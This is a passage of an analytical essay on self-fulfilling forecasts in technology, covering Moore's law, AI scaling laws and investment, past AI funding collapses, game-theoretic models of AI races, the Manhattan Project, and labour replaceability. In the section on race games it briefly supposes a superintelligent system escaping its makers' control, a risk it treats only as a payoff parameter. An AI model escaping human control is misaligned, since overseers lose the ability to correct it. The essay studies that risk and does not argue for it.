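The best-known example of a self-fulfilling forecast about technology is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, published the original forecast in 1965. According to Mollick (2006), it was mainly a forecast about costs. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making it, but also makes a fatal flaw more likely, so at any given time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost of each one. From five data points, Moore saw that this number was doubling every year and predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

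The prediction came true, but Moore's law has stayed true since then partly because people kept changing it. In 1975 Moore revised the doubling time to about two years. Magazines later settled on eighteen months, a figure that Mollick could not trace to any source. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density had doubled about every 26 months. Moore had also left the years 1965 to 1968 blank on his 1975 graph, because no chip from those years came close to the possible limit. Intel's other founder, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in two magazines in 1977 without explaining how Moore had chosen the points, and to readers the graph appeared to show twenty years of unbroken growth.

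Moore recalled that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his forecast, but people later did. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that Moore's law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

Moore's law could bring about the progress it forecast because no company makes chips alone. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and etching machines, each from a different supplier, and each supplier has to begin work years before the others have finished. A supplier earns nothing from a lens that is ready three years before the matching chemicals. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that the law gave these organisations a common target even when they could not see one another's work. He adds that even the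 heads of chip companies were largely locked into the law, because they believed their partners and competitors were.

Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government eventually wrote the target into a national roadmap for chips. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes the roadmap as a set of "industry requirements", the same word van Lente used. One roadmap set a target of shrinking the smallest features on a chip from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.18 in 2001. Intel was selling chips with 0.18-micrometre features by 1999, so companies evidently tried to beat the roadmap's dates.

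Intel had reasons to want everyone to believe in the schedule. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law heavily because Intel depended on other companies for its materials and equipment. They also helped to set up the roadmaps, which strengthened Intel against its competitors. The study presents the law as a tool that Moore designed for such purposes. That is hard to reconcile with his recollection that nobody paid attention in 1975, though he may have seen its uses only later.

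Belief helped keep the industry on schedule, but Mollick also gives much of the credit to competition from Japan. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid 40% of the cost. When most American companies ran late with the next generation of memory chips, Japanese companies released theirs almost two years earlier and took the market. Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would have postponed the whole generation. The American companies were late partly because they had tried to get a head start on the generation after that, so trying to move faster than the trend contributed to their losing the market.

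A shared schedule could not remove the limits set by physics. Moore's 1975 forecast assumed that a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would soon reach the market. The industry expected it too, but natural background radiation corrupted the stored data, and the product failed. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* attributes the long success of Moore's law largely to a lucky property of transistors, which became faster and used less power as they shrank. That benefit largely ran out in the mid-2000s, and chip designers could no longer raise speeds as before. Intel, which had as much reason as anyone to believe in the schedule, planned to ship its 10-nanometre chips in 2016 but could not make them in large volumes until 2019.

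In the model's terms, belief in the forecast seems to have made each generation more likely to arrive on time, as long as engineers had some way to build it.

### Scaling laws as investment plans

AI has its own regularities of this kind, known as scaling laws, which link the compute used in training to a model's performance. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as compute grows:

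loss ∝ compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, as long as the model and its training data grew in proportion. This held over many orders of magnitude.

A lab can use a scaling law to plan its spending. It trains a series of small models, fits a line to their losses, and extends the line to a model that would cost a thousand times as much. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Executives could then tell investors roughly what loss a large training run would reach before anyone paid for it. The law does not predict which new abilities a lower loss will bring or what customers will pay for them, so investors still have to take those on trust.

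Scaling laws do not give dates either. They resemble the astronomers' forecasts about Halley's comet, because a model trained with a given amount of compute will reach about the same loss whatever anyone believes. But a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability also has to assume how fast people will buy compute, and that depends on what they believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain ability needs a hundred times the compute of today's largest training run. If confident investors pay for compute to grow fourfold each year, the ability arrives in a little over three years. If they lose interest and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year as chips get cheaper, it takes almost fourteen. Either forecast could come true if enough investors believed it, and the scaling law would hold in both cases.

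In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $295 billion on capital investments in 2025, and early in 2026 they told investors to expect between $490 billion and $520 billion that year. Their totals include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

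Cloud companies were reporting more demand for AI computing than they could meet, so not all of this spending is a bet on a forecast. But data centres, and the power stations and chip factories that supply them, take years to build and pay for themselves. Whoever funds them must rely on some belief about what AI will be like several years ahead, much as the lens makers had to rely on Moore's law.

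In a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities behind the public's swings of mood. In published notes on the essay, Lockwood quotes this passage and comments that scaling laws are jagged up close and smooth only from a distance, and that people have reinterpreted them so that they still hold, as they did with Moore's law. Lockwood has a point. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that labs had been training their models on far too little text for their size, and revised the recommended balance between the two. Labs later added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which the 2020 scaling law did not cover. But a trend that has continued through several changes of method may be more reliable than any single law. Reinterpreting the laws would be a serious fault only if it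 hid a slowdown, and AI's abilities have kept growing quickly.

Amodei also wrote that AI data centres already account for a substantial fraction of American economic growth, which ties the interests of the technology companies to those of the government. If so, the spending helps to sustain the belief behind it, because a government that relies on the growth has a reason not to interrupt the spending. Amodei considers stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, partly because the formula for building it is so simple and partly because rivals would continue. But he rejects the claim that the danger is inevitable.

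### When pessimism cut off the money

Pessimistic forecasts about AI have also been self-fulfilling. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks could not do.

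The best-known limit is that no choice of weights can make a unit switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, *w*<sub>1</sub> or *w*<sub>2</sub>, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. For the unit to stay off when both inputs are off, *t* must be at least 0. For it to switch on for either input alone, both weights must be greater than *t*. But then the two weights add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on.

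Networks with an extra layer of units can do the task easily, but nobody then had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that research on these networks would also prove "sterile". Unlike their theorems, this was a forecast, and it was wrong.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that specialists could read the results in Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* in quite different ways at the time. In the official history, the book proved that neural networks were a dead end, and researchers sensibly gave them up. Olazaran argues that this reading prevailed because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was becoming established, with its own system for allocating resources and its own authorities. Symbolic AI consists of programs that work with explicit symbols and rules, and Minsky and Papert were among its leaders.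 Researchers rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

If Olazaran is right, pessimism was partly self-fulfilling. Few people worked on networks with several layers, so there were few results, which seemed to justify the lack of funding. Even Werbos's thesis on backpropagation, a way to train such networks, attracted little notice.

The decline also had causes other than the book. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to train multilayer networks and had moved on to other problems before 1969. Better funding might have brought backpropagation into wide use ten years earlier, but for the reason Dafoe gave, the networks would still not have been useful until compute became cheap. Pessimism probably delayed the ideas more than it delayed useful products.

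Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and published his report in 1973. He judged that the field had disappointed the hopes of its founders, especially in robotics and general problem-solving. One of his main reasons was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences as steps are added. A program that considers ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to check, and with twenty steps it has ten billion times as many. The report contributed heavily to a sharp fall in funding, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

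Lighthill was largely right about the methods of the time, but he had reviewed the field's prospects as well as its record, and the cuts made it harder for British researchers to prove him wrong. The government restored funding in 1983 through the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort in advanced computing that included AI. British computers had become faster by then, but the immediate reason was that Japan had announced a project to build intelligent machines, and ministers feared being left behind.

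Research continued in other countries, although American funders also became more sceptical in the 1970s. Lighthill's pessimism therefore greatly affected who did AI research and where, but probably had much less effect on when the world got the technology.

### Telling a self-fulfilling forecast from an accurate one

As Merton saw, a good track record cannot show whether a forecast helped to cause what it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth. The model of belief and investment supports the same conclusion. One technology might have a 0.8 chance of arriving whatever people believe, while another has a 0.8 chance if investors believe in it and a 0.2 chance otherwise. If investors believe in both, the two are equally likely to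 arrive, so a technology's arrival is no evidence of whether its chances depended on belief.

A single case in which few people believed the forecast is better evidence of whether belief matters than any number of popular forecasts that came true. Suppose that, with few believers, a technology has a 0.8 chance of arriving if belief is unnecessary and a 0.2 chance if belief is needed. Its arrival then raises the odds that belief was unnecessary fourfold, and its failure to arrive raises the odds that belief was needed by the same factor.

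On his website, The Technium, Kelly describes a curve of past speed records that the US Air Force drew in the 1950s. The curve implied that a Moon landing would come decades earlier than even enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke expected. Kelly asks whether the curve was self-fulfilling or revealed a deep trend. It seems unlikely to have been self-fulfilling, since hardly anyone believed it. But the landing was not inevitable either, because the American government paid for it in order to beat the Soviet Union, and the landings stopped in 1972. Kelly's readers also know of this curve because it came true, and nobody has collected the curves that turned out wrong.

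Moore's law gives better evidence, because progress can be compared before and after people began to rely on it. By Moore's account, nobody was planning around his forecast in the years up to 1975, yet the number of components on the most complex chips grew faster in those years than it did after the industry adopted the law. Rapid progress therefore did not require belief in the law. The roadmaps may have kept progress regular after the easy improvements had run out, but testing that would require a comparable industry without a roadmap.

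Records of individual decisions can also help. If an investor's papers show that a forecast persuaded her to invest money she would otherwise have put elsewhere, that establishes one step in the loop. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* drew on Moore's own papers and on interviews with engineers, so its account of Intel's motives deserves some weight. Companies' public statements are weaker evidence, because a company may cite a popular forecast to justify something it had already decided to do.

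The years before about 2020 are the closest example of AI developing without widespread belief in it. Most experts did not expect large language models to lead to anything remarkable, yet a few well-funded groups made rapid progress with them. This suggests that AI needed some wealthy believers to get started, but not general enthusiasm. This example does little to explain the present pace, which depends on more money than any small group of enthusiasts could supply.

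A more direct test would be a fall in investment for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis. If AI's abilities kept improving at nearly the same rate, because of better algorithms and cheaper chips, the forecasts of rapid progress would mostly have described progress that would have happened anyway. If progress slowed roughly in line with spending, much of the earlier progress would have depended on investors' confidence.

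## How expecting a rival to build AI starts a race

Investors fund a technology because they hope to profit from it. A government or company may fund one it would rather nobody had, because it expects a rival to build it and fears coming second. Merton's two nations were in this position, each arming because it expected war with the other. Such an expectation can be self-fulfilling only if the rival's choice depends on what it expects the first party to do. Two simple games show when it does.

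### Two games with the same fear

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards highly capable AI or hold back, without first seeing the other's decision. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the country that is choosing.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in one game, 5 in the other | 2 |

If racing alone yields 3, this is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and otherwise prefers to race. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, while racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least two thirds.

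A country that sees a 60% chance of its rival holding back will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back only 2.4. If its rival is equally pessimistic, both race and each gets 2. If both had put the chance at 70%, both would have held back and each would have got 4. The technology and the countries' wishes are the same in both cases, so pessimism alone causes the race. Even two countries that would both like to hold back may fail to do so, because their willingness has to be common knowledge, or close to it. Each must know that the other is willing, know that the other knows the same about it, and so on.

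If racing alone yields 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that everyone held back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 2 + 3*p* from racing and 4*p* from holding back, so racing is better for every possible *p*. Even a country certain that its rival would hold back would race, to get 5 instead of 4. Expecting the rival to race is correct in this game, but it is not self-fulfilling, because the rival would have raced anyway.

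Reassurance can therefore prevent a race in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would cut the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided that inspectors could catch anyone who cheated.

There is no sharp break between the games. If racing alone has a payoff of *T*, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is at least 2 / (6 − *T*). That threshold is 50% when *T* is 2 and 95% when *T* is 3.9. Once *T* exceeds 4, racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back.

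### Which game AI resembles

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a "trust dilemma", or assurance game. Governments might race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. But the same expectation makes the race dangerous, since a rival might go to war to prevent that advantage, and a system that powerful might escape its makers' control. Winning alone is therefore worth less than it appears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

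Whether the payoffs above form a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how likely and how bad losing control is. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if the system stays under control and 0 if it doesn't, and the other payoffs stay the same. A 40% chance of losing control then reduces the average payoff from racing alone to 3, which makes this an assurance game. Any chance above 20% would be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is much worse than losing to a rival, say −10, a 10% chance is enough, because 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5.

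People who disagree about the danger can therefore disagree about which game they are playing. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over as a hoax in a call with the chief executive of Nvidia. Someone who believes that AI takeover is a hoax and that the winner takes everything will see a prisoner's dilemma, even if the real payoffs are those of an assurance game.

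Companies are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than countries are. A lab that races alone keeps the revenue, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the lab. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' position in these terms. However, a government can change its companies' payoffs by passing a law, and nobody has that power over governments.

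It is hard to tell from the labs' statements which of the two games they are playing. In September 2026, the heads of several labs said they wanted everyone to slow down, but players in both games would prefer that. The difference would appear only if a lab became sure that its rivals had stopped and then had to decide whether to stop too.

### How a race wears away safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that are already in a race and have to decide how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

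Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

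*s* = μ / (*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's ability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
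|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, enmity and extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, as expected. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to gamble. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. If everyone's ability is public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 over the second team means a safety level of 0.3, and so a 70% risk of disaster.

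The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real labs. The model also assumes that teams cannot leave the race and that dropping a precaution always saves time. It is more useful for showing that a leader has a reason to be careless when a rival is close behind, but can take its time if it knows it is far ahead. The Americans who built the first atomic bomb did not know that they were far ahead of Germany for most of the project.

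### The German bomb that nobody built

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had realised five years earlier that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. He now feared that Germany would use one in a weapon. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had largely written.

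The letter warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and ended with two signs that Germany was interested. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. Both claims were true, but neither showed that Germany was building a bomb.

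The letter led Roosevelt to set up a committee, which began with a grant of $6,000. A much stronger push toward the Manhattan Project came in 1941, when a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and could affect the outcome of the war. Fear of Germany also motivated the British work. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had told the British government that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one.

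Germany had started a uranium programme in 1939, but early in 1942 its army decided that a weapon would come too late for the war and gave up control of most of the research. That June Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years. Speer approved a modest budget, and the scientists concentrated on building a reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. The Germans never achieved one, though they were still trying in Haigerloch in the spring of 1945.

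In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. By then the Manhattan Project was well under way and had other purposes, including the war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but it was out of date by the time the United States was spending heavily on its own. The fear led the people who held it to build a bomb, but it was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because it never led Germany to build one. The Soviet Union learned of the work from spies, then built its own bomb and tested it in 1949. The Americans' expectation of a nuclear rival did come true, but the rival was the Soviet Union rather than Germany.

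This race involved a mistake about what Germany could do and was doing, so better intelligence might have helped prevent it. More trust would not have, because nobody in Washington would have believed a promise from Hitler. Without the fear of Germany, the bomb would probably have come years later, since a government at peace seems unlikely to have spent about $2 billion on a weapon that might not work.

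### Labs that warnings helped to found

Warnings about AI have had a similar effect. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when Legg already considered advanced AI a serious danger to humanity. They met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had spent years warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

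Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, an early investor who said he had invested partly to keep an eye on AI, did not trust Google with AI and tried to stop the sale. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

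Dario Amodei and colleagues later left OpenAI, partly because they distrusted its leaders on safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Much like Altman in his message, Anthropic has since argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have labs that care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Each group of founders had a reasonable argument for starting a lab. A careful lab may set standards that others copy, and some safety research needs access to the most capable models. But each new lab gave the existing ones another rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when μ = 1, enmity is full and teams have no knowledge of ability, a single team with no rivals takes every precaution, while three competing teams produce a 67% risk of disaster. The founders could fairly object that this calculation has every team choose the same level of safety, which excludes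 a lab that is more careful than the rest.

The effect on pace is easier to see. Altman had proposed OpenAI so that Google would not be first, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google to hurry out a chatbot and then merge its two main AI research groups. Google might have sped up within a few years anyway as the technology improved, so nobody can say how much sooner it did so because of the rivalry.

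OpenAI tried to plan for the end of a race in its 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. An assurance game rewards this kind of conditional restraint, but the restraint also requires a lab to trust a rival's values. A lack of such trust was one reason for founding both OpenAI and Anthropic.

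### "The Chinese won't pause"

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei called AI's progress "inexorable" and wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By steering he meant changing AI's direction, including the order in which people build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce it to society.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." If every company in the democratic countries slowed down or stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how to convince them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement.

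The argument is weaker for companies than for countries. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wants regulation and industry standards to govern the race between companies in democracies. For authoritarian countries, he proposes withholding chips and the machines that make them. This would slow those countries for a few years, and democracies could use the lead to build AI more carefully. The plan assumes that policy can slow AI development in China by years, and it works only if democracies use their lead for safety.

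In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise this second problem about a similar plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. They object that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They add that China might attack before the United States reached its goal.

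On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Taken literally, Bessent's "because" implies an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would race even if China paused, so China's plans would make no difference. But he may not have meant it literally. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he had said in May that the two countries could hold useful talks on AI because the United States was ahead. A government that values the lead for its own sake might keep racing whatever China did.

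### Whether China is racing

Researchers questioned this way of talking well before the present boom. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both describing AI as a race and actually racing, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also acknowledged that the language reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

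American technology companies have since done much to spread the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI, an argument that is convenient for people who would have to comply with the regulation.

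Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China has not acted as though it were trying to build superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China's race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

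Remarks by Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, show some sign of this. According to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, Gao accused the United States of seeking dominance in AI and said that China would never allow any country to achieve it. He gave this as the reason China is committed to leading in AI. Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, so his remarks are weak evidence of why it acts as it does, but they are what one would expect from the assurance game.

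The main reply is that the rivalry is real, whoever first called it a race. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* cites American concern about Chinese models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much. The day Bessent spoke, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, possibly with their government's knowledge. China's leaders see AI as a source of economic growth and global power, and Mint notes that senior executives in its AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown. Even a country that is not aiming for superintelligence could overtake one that stops developing AI.

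This evidence shows that China competes hard in AI, which is less than Bessent claimed. It does not show how China would respond if the United States proposed a joint slowdown. The accusation of copying slightly weakens his case, because if Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models, an American pause would slow them too, at least until they caught up. It is uncertain by how much, since they also do original research, as DeepSeek did before R1.

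China's stated position is that the two countries should cooperate on safety while AI continues to develop. After Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposals an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei had openly argued for denying China chips. Restrictions that give one side a lead can also make the other side less willing to believe an offer of restraint.

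Later that month, President Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Xi also called for keeping AI under human control. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

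These agreements do not commit either country to slowing down, and a limit on pace would be hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for human-level AI and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

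Even without a limit, talks could make each side somewhat more confident that the other will show restraint. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Better tests could make both countries' systems safer. But the race model gives the two governments a reason to be selective about what else they share, because precise news that a rival is close behind could tempt the leader to skip those tests.

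## Who takes the job when a researcher turns it down

A lab that fears its rivals has little reason to leave a post empty. If a researcher turns down its offer, it approaches the next candidate, who leaves a job at a smaller AI company. That company hires someone from a university, and the university appoints a physicist who was about to go into banking. All the AI jobs are then filled, and only the bank is a person short. But if the smaller company can't find anyone suitable at a salary it can afford, it drops a project, and AI research has one fewer worker even though the lab filled its post.

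Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. Whoever takes the declined job may leave another job open, which someone else may then fill, and so on. Replaceability depends on how often these chains end with someone hired from outside AI and how often they end with a job left empty. The basic supply and demand model can help estimate both.

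### The share of the work that disappears

Elasticity measures how strongly a quantity responds to a price. When pay for a job rises by 1%, the elasticity of labour supply, *e*<sub>s</sub>, is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to do it, and the elasticity of labour demand, *e*<sub>d</sub>, is the percentage decrease in the number of workers employers want.

Suppose a field employs *N* researchers and one of them leaves it. Employers compete for the rest, so pay rises by a small fraction *x*. The higher pay attracts *N* × *e*<sub>s</sub> × *x* newcomers and leads employers to give up *N* × *e*<sub>d</sub> × *x* posts. Together, these must make up for the one person who left:

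*N* × *e*<sub>s</sub> × *x* + *N* × *e*<sub>d</sub> × *x* = 1

Solving for *x* and putting it into the number of abandoned posts gives the share of one worker's labour that the field loses overall:

*r* = *e*<sub>d</sub> / (*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>)

The table works this out for two invented fields of 1,000 researchers each.

| | Many others can do the work | Few others can do the work |
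|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of supply | 2 | 0.125 |
| Elasticity of demand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of doubling pay on the number of willing workers | Four times as many | 9% more |
| Rise in pay after one person leaves | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| Newcomers | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Posts that disappear (*r*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

These figures are averages, since an employer cannot hire 0.8 of a researcher. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, written for 80,000 Hours, O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan (2014) explains that one worker more or less will not affect most employers' plans, but may affect an employer that was already close to changing them. If 1,000 departures would close 200 posts, each departure closes 0.2 of a post on average, even though most close none.

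Replacement is complete only in extreme cases, such as when employers must fill a fixed number of posts and have a queue of qualified applicants, as British medical schools do. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* points to the opposite extreme, firms such as the trading company Jane Street that hire every qualified person they can find. Someone who turns down such a firm leaves it one worker short, so *r* is 1. A commenter replied that the firm's standard for "qualified" probably depends on how crowded the industry is, and that the firm would slowly lower that standard if people stayed away. In the same discussion, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that each person who enters an ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job.

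The answer also depends on whether we consider one lab or the whole field. A single lab can recruit from all the others, so its supply of workers is very elastic and it can usually replace someone who says no. The supply to the whole field is less elastic, because the field can grow only by attracting people from other work or training new ones. So even if a lab can replace an engineer who turns it down, AI research as a whole may still lose something.

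Good estimates of the two elasticities are rare. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how readily nurses move to an individual hospital, one of which put the elasticity of supply between 1.3 and 3.8 and the other at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, *r* could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.83. Frontier AI research is a newer and less typical market than nursing, so any single figure for it is a guess.

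### The gap between the first and second candidate

The formula counts all workers as equally good. If the newcomers do the work less well than the person who left, by a proportion *g*, the total loss rises from *r* to *r* + (1 − *r*) × *g*. When *g* is 15%, the loss rises from 20% to 32% of one person's work in the first field, and from 80% to 83% in the second. The gap in quality therefore matters most where replacements are easy to find.

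Employers offer a job first to the person they think is best, which is some reason to expect the replacement to be less able than the person who refused. But interviews are unreliable, and a lab rarely has only one post to fill. If it hires the top 100 people on a list and one of them refuses, number 101 gets in, whoever refused. The gap in ability is large if number 5 refused and tiny if number 100 did.

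80,000 Hours helped popularise the idea that a worker's own effect is small because someone else would have taken the job. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd (2015) apologised for sometimes oversimplifying it. The organisation had occasionally suggested that the direct effect of taking a job is typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend jobs that might do harm. Todd stressed that skilled posts often stay empty when the first choice declines, and that even if replaceability halves the large harm a worker does, the remaining harm is still large.

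### What researchers' pay reveals

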